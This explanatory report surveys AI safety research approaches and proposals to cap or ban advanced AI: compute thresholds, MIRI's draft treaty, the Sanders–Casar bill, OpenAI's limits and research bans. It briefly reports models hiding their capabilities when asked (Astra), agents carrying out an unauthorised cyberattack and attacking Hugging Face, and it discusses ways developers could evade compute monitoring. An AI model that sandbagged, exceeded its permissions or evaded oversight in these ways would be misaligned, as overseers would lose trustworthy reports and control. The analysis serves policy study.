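Early results were mixed. In 2025, Anthropic built an agent to search for the same hidden aim that its human teams had looked for. A single agent found it in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42%. This was useful for a first attempt and faster than waiting for a team of specialists, but a single agent's failure to find a problem was very little evidence that there was none.

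AI may help less with alignment than with capability, because alignment work is harder to check. Researchers can test whether a new training method lowers the loss, but they can't test in advance whether a superintelligence will be safe in the same way, and they have no tool like Lean to check such a claim. An untrustworthy model might also do poor safety research on purpose. This is a practical concern because Astra was able to underperform unnoticed when testers told it to, though nobody has shown that it does so unprompted.

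Researchers can make progress by studying the problem at a smaller scale. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, and on language tasks the result performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor but lost some of its ability by copying the supervisor's mistakes. The experiment therefore gives reason for both hope and caution about people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

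### Methods designed to be safer

Other researchers want to change the way developers build AI, so that safety depends less on reading or correcting a finished network.

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others described a family of AI designs with formal safety guarantees. Each design needs a model of the world, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier that either proves the system will meet that definition or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

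It is easy to prove limits on the output of a single unit. The unit from the start of this report has weights of 0.5 and 0.1. If its first input is always between 1 and 3 and its second between 2 and 4, its output must lie between (0.5 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = 0.7 and (0.5 × 3) + (0.1 × 4) = 1.9. An engineer can guarantee, without testing every input, that the output never exceeds 2. In a network of 300 units, each unit may either pass on its sum or output zero, which allows up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. In 2017, Katz and colleagues found a way to rule out most combinations without checking them. They proved several properties of networks of this size meant to help aircraft avoid collisions, but leading models are many millions of times larger.

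Dalrymple and his colleagues don't need to verify the whole network, however. A neural network can propose a plan or a program, and the verifier needs to check only that proposal, as Lean checks a proof. The rest of the design is harder, because nobody knows how to write "do no serious harm to people" in formal terms, and a proof about a model of the world guarantees nothing if the model is wrong. The approach is most promising for limited jobs such as running a power grid. The British research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme to develop it.

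In 2025 Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and estimate the probability that a statement is true, but would not be an agent with goals in the world. It would consist largely of neural networks, trained to weigh competing explanations by Bayes' rule instead of imitating or pleasing people. People could use it for research, or to block another system's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

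The limit such a guard places on the probability of harm has to be extremely low. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. The guard's estimates would also have to be accurate in situations absent from its training data. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea, but no full-scale Scientist AI is publicly known.

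Cognitive emulation, which the London company Conjecture proposed in 2023, would break a task into steps that a person could follow, and have ordinary software or a deliberately limited language model do each one. It doesn't involve scanning brains. People could check the reasoning at each step, and no single network would be capable enough to be dangerous. No system of this kind with general abilities is publicly known, and Sutton's bitter lesson suggests that one would struggle to compete.

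Banning neural networks as a method would forbid the central parts of Scientist AI and cognitive emulation, and leave most verifiers with little worth checking. Limiting the largest training runs, or autonomous systems above a certain capability, would allow more research on all of these designs.

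## Limits set by computing power or capability

Some of the main proposals for restricting advanced AI limit the computation that goes into a system, and others prohibit systems with certain abilities. None would ban neural networks as such, and all would leave most of today's networks legal.

### What a literal ban would sweep in

A ban on neural networks would affect far more than the companies trying to build AGI. Neural networks turn speech into text for phone users, deaf television viewers and doctors who dictate their notes. Banks use them to spot card fraud, and were already using them in the 1990s to read handwritten cheques.

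Some of the worst losses would be in medicine. In Sweden, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to breast screening with or without software that scores each mammogram for risk. With the software, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and did 44% fewer readings.

Legislators would also have to define a neural network. The single unit described at the start of this report computes the same kind of weighted sum as linear regression, which economists use daily and spreadsheets use to draw trend lines. A definition that included single units would therefore ban linear regression. Requiring several layers would avoid this, but developers could still build large trained systems from other components, such as decision trees. Legislators could exempt small networks, but the ban would then apply only above a size threshold.

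Small networks would be very hard to police. ResNet-50, a standard network for sorting images, is a common starting point for programs that read medical scans. Training it takes about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which one modern AI chip can do in less than a day.

A few texts do name neural networks. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the office of the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, lists them in its definition of artificial intelligence, alongside "cognitive architectures", which are often symbolic programs. The definition closely follows the wording of a 2018 US defence law and does not restrict what people may build. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, does propose restricting neural networks, but only very large or very fast ones.

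### Why regulators count computation

Training computation is much easier to regulate than a method. A developer can estimate it before a run starts, because training a transformer takes about six operations per weight for every token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens took an estimated 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200,000 times as much as ResNet-50. A threshold on training compute can therefore separate large language models from nearly everything that hospitals and phone makers use, without requiring a definition of intelligence. Large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which governments can track.

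Most existing thresholds only impose duties on developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to test the model and report serious incidents. The proposals below would ban training above similar thresholds.

### Aguirre's limits on size and speed

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) called for indefinite limits on the total computation used to train any one neural network and on how fast it may run. He wants to stop short of systems that are better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. He argues that people can get almost all the benefits they want from weaker systems, and can always build stronger ones later if they judge them safe enough, preferably with proof.

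Aguirre's reference point for training is 10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. He thought this might be the point at which AI goes from competing with people to surpassing them. The largest published estimate for a training run is now 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times higher, and it is still disputed whether the leading models are AGI. But Aguirre wanted a margin of safety, so a limit that proved lower than necessary would not defeat his purpose.

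The limit on speed exists because people can't supervise a system that thinks far faster than they do. Aguirre estimated that a GPT-4-like model needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second to process text as fast as a person does. He relied on a leaked document that gave 560 trillion operations per token, and assumed that people think at about seven tokens a second.

The leaked figure is almost certainly wrong by a factor of a thousand. A network does about two operations per weight for each token it writes, so 560 trillion operations would imply 280 trillion weights, far more than anyone attributes to GPT-4. With 560 billion operations per token, matching a person takes only

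5.6 × 10^11 × 7 ≈ 4 × 10^12 operations a second.

A limit of 10^16 would then let such a model write about 18,000 tokens a second, or 2,500 times his figure for human thought. In practice the tokens would be spread over many conversations, because moving the weights in and out of memory slows each one. Still, a speed limit meant to hold AI to a human pace would have to be much lower than his estimate suggests.

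A limit on each network also doesn't restrict how many copies may run. Aguirre himself warns that many capable systems working in parallel would probably be superhuman as a group. Slowing each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have stopped them from dividing up the work. Regulators would need to add up the computation used by all cooperating copies and decide when separate programs count as one system.

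### MIRI's thresholds and the 16-chip limit

MIRI's draft treaty has lower limits and a fuller plan for enforcing them. Scher and colleagues would let anyone train a system with up to 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to get approval and accept monitoring. New training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, but people could keep using existing models.

Many models already exceed the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Chinchilla would have needed approval, and so would DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which is harmless but took more than 10^23 FLOP by outside estimates.

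Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities. They set low limits because limits that are too high could be disastrous, and because better algorithms and data will make a 10^24-FLOP model more capable by the time any treaty takes effect. 10^24 also happens to be the central estimate for the computation a human brain performs while growing up. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AGI would need only about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a developer could train one without asking for approval.

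To enforce the thresholds, the treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second with eight-bit numbers. If a training run uses half of that capacity, which is a common assumption, 16 chips perform

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.

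They reach 10^22 FLOP after about 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about two years. With the 16-bit numbers that many developers use, both times double. So a small group could secretly cross the approval threshold in a week or two, but it would need years to reach the scale that the treaty prohibits.

Reaching 10^22 FLOP takes about 2,800 chip-hours, or roughly $8,400 at a rental price of $3 an hour. Reaching 10^24 FLOP costs about $840,000. Many start-ups and some university groups can afford these sums, so the treaty would bind them as well as the largest companies.

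### Finding the chips

A coalition led by the United States and China would first have to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues propose doing this with sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, short-notice inspections and whistleblower reports. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies design the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest patterns.

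Electricity use would reveal the largest sites but not the smallest. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so two servers use about as much power as 17 average American homes, and someone could hide them in an ordinary office building. A site with 100,000 chips draws more than 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. The methods therefore work best for finding sites where someone could train a leading model quickly.

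### Checking what the chips do

Once chips are in monitored facilities, inspectors have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running a finished one. Chips training a large network constantly exchange corrections to keep every copy of the weights the same. The weights don't change when chips run a finished network, and groups of chips can work almost independently.

Inspectors can use this difference. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check that it produces those snapshots.

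They needn't check every chip. If a fraction f of the chips is secretly working on a forbidden run and inspectors examine n at random, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 2% of the chips are in secret use, a sample of 100 gives an 87% chance of discovery, and a sample of 200 gives 98%. This assumes that the owner can't tamper with the records. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, and would give inspectors continuing physical access until those exist.

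Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use. During it, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use to an inspector, and its weights change only occasionally. A developer could also run the attempts in one facility and the updates in another. Inspectors would have to detect changes to the weights as well as monitor the traffic between chips.

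Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a language model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 machines of eight H100s each on three continents. If each machine had been in its own building, every site would have been within the 16-chip limit. The run took six weeks and used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the approval threshold. At the same pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take nearly two years. A secret network would need to be much bigger to finish such a run sooner, and would involve more people who might reveal it.

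The limit does much less to stop people from running a powerful model that already exists. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for all 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-R1. On Carlsmith's central estimate, they also do about as many operations a second as 16 human brains. Someone who stole the weights of an AGI might be able to run it on a half-million-dollar cluster outside any monitored facility. The treaty depends on preventing anyone from training such a model, and it would restrict some research on better algorithms for the same reason.

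### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill sets a higher threshold than MIRI does and adds a ban based on capability. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence.

The proposed pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. If integer operations didn't count, developers could stay under the threshold by doing part of the arithmetic in whole numbers. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify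 or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. One is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. It has 405 billion weights and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A university that adapted its own copy to a new language would break the law during the pause, although the model has been public since 2024. DeepSeek-R1 is below the American trigger but above the threshold for MIRI's prohibition.

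The condition for ending the pause creates odd incentives. A president who disliked the pause could end it only by setting up the regulator that Sanders and Casar want, while one who favoured it could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

The permanent ban doesn't depend on computation, so its scope depends on its definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors changed. An early summary from Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have included AGI under most definitions, and perhaps models already on sale. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, their announcement of the bill covered AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, so a system that only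 matched people would no longer meet that part of the definition. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity.

The bill's list of warning signs may also bring today's models under the ban. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that nobody could develop, deploy, own or fund superintelligence, or any system that shows certain warning signs of it. These include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack during a test in July. If one such incident is enough, the ban would apply to leading models at once, whatever their makers thought about superintelligence.

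The department would supervise the removal of such abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by training them out of it. Removal would be hard to verify, since no one can yet show that a large network has lost an ability completely.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government could dissolve a company and seize its assets. HK01 reports that employees who did not make the decisions could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. Employees would therefore have a strong reason to refuse illegal work or report it. If the work is easy to hide, this would help inspectors more than the prison terms for executives.

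The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari urged them to make the pause and the ban a priority from the first day. Both versions of the bill were still in committee when Landes reviewed them later that month in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors would have to start again. President Trump could also veto a new version. His administration has ruled out compulsory licences for new models, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

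In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has put forward a bill, but backbench bills seldom become law without the government's support.

### The superintelligence statement

The best-known call for a ban sets no threshold. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

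The wording made it easy for people who fear mass unemployment and people who fear extinction to sign together without agreeing on a limit in FLOP. But a legislature would still have to decide what superintelligence is, how to detect it before anyone finishes building it, and how much disagreement a consensus allows. Researchers who have argued for years over whether language models can reason may not reach a consensus quickly. The conditions could therefore keep the prohibition in place for a very long time, as some signatories want.

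Even so, the statement calls only for a moratorium. The American bill has no such conditions for superintelligence, and lifting its ban would take another act of Congress.

### OpenAI's rising limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on how far AI may surpass people, and raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

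Scher and colleagues at MIRI would stop because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, while Altman and Brockman want a limit even if someone finds out how. The two sides also disagree about what to do now, since OpenAI says it is imperative to continue building smarter AI.

Developers would measure progress by perplexity and other tests. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor a model, which gets harder as models improve. OpenAI also wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September.

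A limit on perplexity, unlike a limit on FLOP, stays equally strict as training methods become more efficient. In the earlier scaling-law example, training a network with 700 billion weights on 14 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP and reaches a loss of 1.886. If a better method reached that loss with a tenth of the computation, a limit of 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP would let the developer continue to a much lower loss, while a loss limit of 1.886 would still stop the run at 1.886. The developer can also watch the loss during training and stop at the limit.

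But perplexity doesn't measure how far ahead of people a model is. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) asked people to guess the next token in ordinary web text and found that people did worse than even quite small language models. By this measure, AI surpassed people years ago, when it could barely hold a conversation. The industry would have to choose its limits using other evidence and then translate them into perplexity.

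If a low perplexity meant a halt, companies would also have a reason to keep it high, whereas they now want it low. A company could keep certain kinds of code out of pretraining, score worse on the test and add the code later. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which improves reasoning without lowering perplexity. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because OpenAI's published values are measured on its own private code.

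InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. A company that ignored the limits would face no stated penalty. In the proposal, Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They have asked other developers to make the same commitment.

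### The proposals side by side

The American bill has two rows because its pause and its ban use different tests.

| Proposal | What it measures | Who decides | What ends the restriction | Existing models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Training computation and running speed of a neural network | Governments acting together | A judgement that stronger systems are safe | Those well above GPT-4's 10^25 FLOP |
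| MIRI's draft treaty | Training computation and number of chips | A council led by the US and China | Methods for building superintelligence safely, possibly after decades | None, but nobody could train another DeepSeek-R1 |
| American bill, pause | Training computation of 10^25 operations or more | Department of Artificial Intelligence | A fully staffed department with safety rules | More than 30 by mid-2025, which nobody could modify |
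| American bill, ban | Performance above people's, or dangerous abilities | Department of Artificial Intelligence | A new act of Congress | Possibly the leading models, because of the warning signs |
| Superintelligence statement | Superintelligence, with no test given | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support | None |
| OpenAI | Perplexity and other tests | Developers, with the role of governments left open | Each limit rises when safeguards are good enough | None named |

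Of these proposals, only Aguirre's depends on a system being a neural network. A limit on training computation would still not cover a brain emulation, which might involve no training, but MIRI's 16-chip limit might apply to the computers that ran it.

### How well computation tracks danger

The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to what it can do. In early 2025 DeepSeek trained a model with only 1.5 billion weights on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, and the small model beat GPT-4o on two tests of competition mathematics. It was based on a model that Alibaba had trained on roughly 19 trillion tokens, which brought its total training computation to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4o above 10^25. The American bill would not cover the small model, but MIRI's treaty would require approval for it.

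The small model was far worse than GPT-4o at most other tasks, so the example mainly shows that computation is a poor guide to any single skill. It is a better guide to a model's range of skills. A threshold is therefore more useful against AGI than against a model that specialises in designing pathogens, which might need much less computation than a good chatbot.

Copying R1's answers took little computation, but R1 itself took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a rule also has to specify whether R1's computation counts towards the copy's total. Counting it could put almost any model trained on another model's text over the limit, but excluding it lets developers stay under the limit by training new models on the output of existing ones. Aguirre acknowledges that starting from a finished AI can take considerably less computation.

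A limit on computing power also needs to define what counts as one operation. Aguirre notes that the same hardware can be up to ten times faster or slower depending on the precision of the numbers, and he suggests converting everything to 16-bit operations. Without a conversion, developers using 16-bit and four-bit numbers would reach the limit after the same number of operations, even though each 16-bit operation does more work.

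Hooker, who argued that neural networks owe much of their success to suitable hardware, concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also in 2024, accepted many of these faults but defended thresholds as a first filter. They argued that regulators should use computation to decide which models to examine more closely, and other evidence to decide what to do about them. Their defence is persuasive for rules like the European Union's, where a false alarm means a company has to do some testing, but much weaker for a ban, where a false alarm would stop a harmless project.

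### Testing for capability

A ban on capabilities directly targets the danger, but regulators usually can't apply it until the danger exists. Pachocki can predict his models' perplexity but doesn't know which abilities will appear next. Once a company has trained a model that can break into well-defended computers, someone may steal the weights, and the model may use the ability before testing is finished, as OpenAI's agents did.

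Test results also depend on the software around the model. A regulator who tested Astra on ARC Prize's games with only the standard harness would have badly underestimated its capability. Users can also connect a model to better tools after release, so a model that was legal in March could exceed a legal capability limit in June without further training.

A model may also hide its capabilities, as Astra did when its testers asked it to. A company that stood to lose a multibillion-dollar product would have a motive to ask its model to do the same.

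Some abilities can't be tested directly. Both versions of the American definition cover AI that could disempower humanity, and no one can safely let a system try. Evaluators have to test parts of the ability, such as hacking, deception or running without supervision, and guess from the results whether the system has the whole ability.

Regulators can reduce the delay by requiring tests during training, for example at 10^25 FLOP and again each time the computation doubles. A developer training to 10^26 would then stop for further tests at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25. A dangerous ability that the tests can detect would grow for at most one doubling before someone found it. The developer could still go too far, but with tests only at 10^25 and 10^26, the ability could grow undetected through a tenfold increase in computation.

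Under this arrangement, the amount of computation determines when a model is tested, and its capability determines whether training may continue. The arrangement still needs tests that work and a regulator willing to stop a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars when the results are ambiguous. MIRI's fixed prohibition avoids that decision but stops many runs that would have been harmless.

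## Banning the research itself

A limit on computation works only as long as dangerous AI takes a lot of computation to train. Better algorithms reduce that amount, so some people who want to prevent superintelligence would also ban research on better algorithms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's draft treaty has two articles on such a ban. It would cover experiments, publications and teaching, even by people who never train a large model.

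### Why a hardware limit may not be enough

Scher and colleagues worry first about the steady improvement of algorithms. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, then after 4.2 years a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today, the most that MIRI's treaty would allow, would take only

10^24 / 3^4.2 ≈ 10^22 FLOP.

A developer could then train it without approval in about a week on the 16 H100s that the treaty would leave unmonitored. Regulators could keep lowering both limits, but 16 H100s do only about as much work as 100 high-end gaming cards. After four years of threefold annual gains, one gaming card could do what 16 H100s do now, and regulators would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

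The threefold rate comes from years when companies could test ideas at any scale they could afford. It would probably be lower under a hardware limit, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, which developers could no longer run.

Sudden jumps are harder to plan for. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Its designers trained their largest version with about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, on eight chips in three and a half days. That is less than a four-hundredth of the amount that would require approval under MIRI's treaty, so limits on computation alone would not have stopped the experiment. *Why a research ban?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits the transformer paper with starting the revolution in language models. It adds that nobody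 knows how many more breakthroughs, whether one or five, it will take before AI can build smarter AI by itself.

The last worry is that something other than today's neural networks will succeed with far less computation. Byrnes's guess at the computation a brain-like AGI would need is below MIRI's approval threshold. Scher and colleagues point out that a treaty against machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop other methods to escape it. A ban on neural networks as such would have the same weakness.

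### What Article VIII covers

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI, or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- methods of training across scattered sites, or of getting around the computation thresholds
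- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chips are on the list because efficient ones use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. The concern about scattered sites has some support from a simulation described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), in which a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, split into groups too small to trigger monitoring. Prime Intellect and others have already published methods for training across scattered sites, so a ban could prevent improvements but not make the basic technique secret.

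Research on particular applications stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities. The draft encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks.

A Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Prohibited research would be illegal, and countries would also have to stop anyone from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The ban would cover all these activities so that nobody could evade it by dividing the work. If a company in one country hired a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop their part.

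If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could alone make a line of research illegal immediately by changing the definition of restricted research. The change would last 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

Article VIII also extends beyond machine learning. In their notes, Scher and colleagues leave room to add connectomics (mapping the wiring of brains), brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and traditional symbolic AI, if any of these seems likely to lead to superintelligence. Connectomics is mainly a branch of neuroscience, and the people who mapped the fruit fly's brain were not trying to build AI. But MIRI aims to stop superintelligence by every route, so the ban has to be able to cover all of them.

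*Article VIII*, as it appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is stricter. It restricts all research into AI methods beyond machine learning, whether or not they look promising, and has no general exemption for applications. It also covers all improvements in the efficiency of frontier AI, not just dramatic ones. The website presents the treaty as an illustration, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its authors are not well versed in international law.

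### Three borderline cases

Suppose a university group finds an optimiser, a rule for adjusting weights, that trains language models with 30% less computation. Scher and colleagues include optimisers among the methods used to create frontier models, so this is the type of research Article VIII covers. But the article applies only if the reduction in computation is dramatic or the improvement in ability is significant. A 30% reduction equals about four months of progress at the threefold annual rate, and a lawyer could argue for or against applying the article.

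Steady progress consists of small improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, improvements that averaged only about 4% added up to a 33-fold speed-up. If Article VIII allows small improvements, it allows the steady progress that MIRI considers the first reason for a ban, but if it forbids them, it covers a large share of ordinary machine-learning research. In their notes, Scher and colleagues favour the broader reading, since they want to prohibit all research that might make AI more efficient to train. As another safeguard, the treaty would let developers use only methods on an approved list in training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so someone could invent the optimiser but not use it openly at scale.

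A team studying how a language model works may find a mechanism that also suggests a better design, and something like this happened in 2022. Anthropic's researchers described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that came next then will come next again. Later that year, researchers mostly at Stanford used tests based on this behaviour to design H3, a language model that replaced most of the attention with a calculation that needs less computing power.

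No article in MIRI's draft mentions interpretability. The study of induction heads would probably be legal because it explains existing models, while H3 would probably be restricted because it makes them more efficient. A team that found such a design by accident would be expected to report it through the secure channel that Article IX requires each country to set up, and could not publish it if the division classed it as prohibited. Other safety researchers might then be unable to check the finding or build on it. This would be a serious drawback, because one of MIRI's suggested conditions for ending the halt is a strong field of alignment research with years of success, so slowing interpretability could prolong the halt.

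A network that reads medical scans is the easiest of the three cases. It doesn't advance general ability, takes far less than 10^22 FLOP to train, and belongs to a field that the draft encourages. The treaty's technical body could allow medical projects to exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and want to clarify that it excludes image recognition.

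But exempt research can produce restricted knowledge. ResNet, an image-recognition network, introduced shortcuts that let information skip layers, which made very deep networks much easier to train. Transformers use the same shortcuts. If a hospital's researchers made a similar discovery during the ban, they could keep their scanner software, but publishing the idea behind it might be a crime.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban should name concrete precursors and clear thresholds, as nuclear treaties did. MIRI's limits on training meet this standard, since anyone can tell whether a planned run exceeds 10^24 FLOP, but its limits on research don't, because nobody can say in advance how much an idea will advance AI. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* focuses on a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better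 AI. Regulators would still have to decide how much help from AI makes a project illegal, and leading companies already use AI in much of their research.

### How many people would be involved

*Article IX*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules and imposes penalties. The treaty's own staff would develop international checks. These could include interviewing people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, monitoring their jobs and whereabouts, and placing full-time auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could oversee them to prevent misconduct.

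Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can advance the most capable AI. They give estimates for several groups:

| Group | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People trusted to develop a leading model with a huge budget | Under 150 | Judgement of David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI lab |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 contributors named for six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
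| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI websites and students on a popular course |

A government could probably keep track of the first two groups, but the people who matter most for a sudden jump may be outside them. The transformer paper had only eight authors, and nobody could have known beforehand to watch them.

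The experiments are also easy to hide. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of the new methods with fewer than eight H100s, and MIRI's treaty lets anyone own twice that many without monitoring. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

### Catching a secret project

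Scher lists 28 ways to check or strengthen compliance, and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the best for finding secret projects. Whistleblowers could receive money, and asylum for themselves and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays its whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects.

This works best against large projects. If each member has an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that somebody reports it is

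1 − 0.99^n,

where n is the number of members. That is 87% for a project of 200 people but only about 10% for a project of ten.

A small group that found a better method would still need many chips to make full use of it. Most large clusters would be in monitored facilities, where inspectors would compare the training code with the list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research, and the inspectors could stop the training run. This is one of Scher's strongest proposals because it doesn't depend on finding the researchers. The check fails if the researchers have a large secret data centre, or if their method is so efficient that they don't need one.

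Scher favours automatic review for organisations that declare their work. An AI system would read all their code and report only possible violations, so that inspectors need not see trade secrets. Developers would have to ensure that nobody could fool this system and that it did not help people cheat.

Most of the effect would come from people obeying the law. *Why a research ban?* estimates that outlawing the publication of new AI algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies. If 0.1% of the people at top conferences carried on, about 70 would remain. Scher himself expects research effort to fall only to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative.

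If progress is proportional to effort, cutting research effort to a tenth would reduce the annual gain from threefold to about 12%. A hundredfold gain would then take 42 years instead of about four. That is a long delay for an imperfect ban, but the calculation assumes that people do the research and that progress is smooth, when a single breakthrough could eliminate decades of the delay.

AI systems may also take over the research. They are easy to copy and never resign or report their employers. Scher thinks that once they can do AI research well, a secret project will need only chips, not scarce human experts. He therefore considers ways to keep AI bad at research, such as limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. That would make a ban easier to enforce, but people would lose much of what they now use AI for.

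### Earlier restrictions on knowledge

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, mainly to show that governments and scientists have restricted research before, rather than to show how well those restrictions worked.

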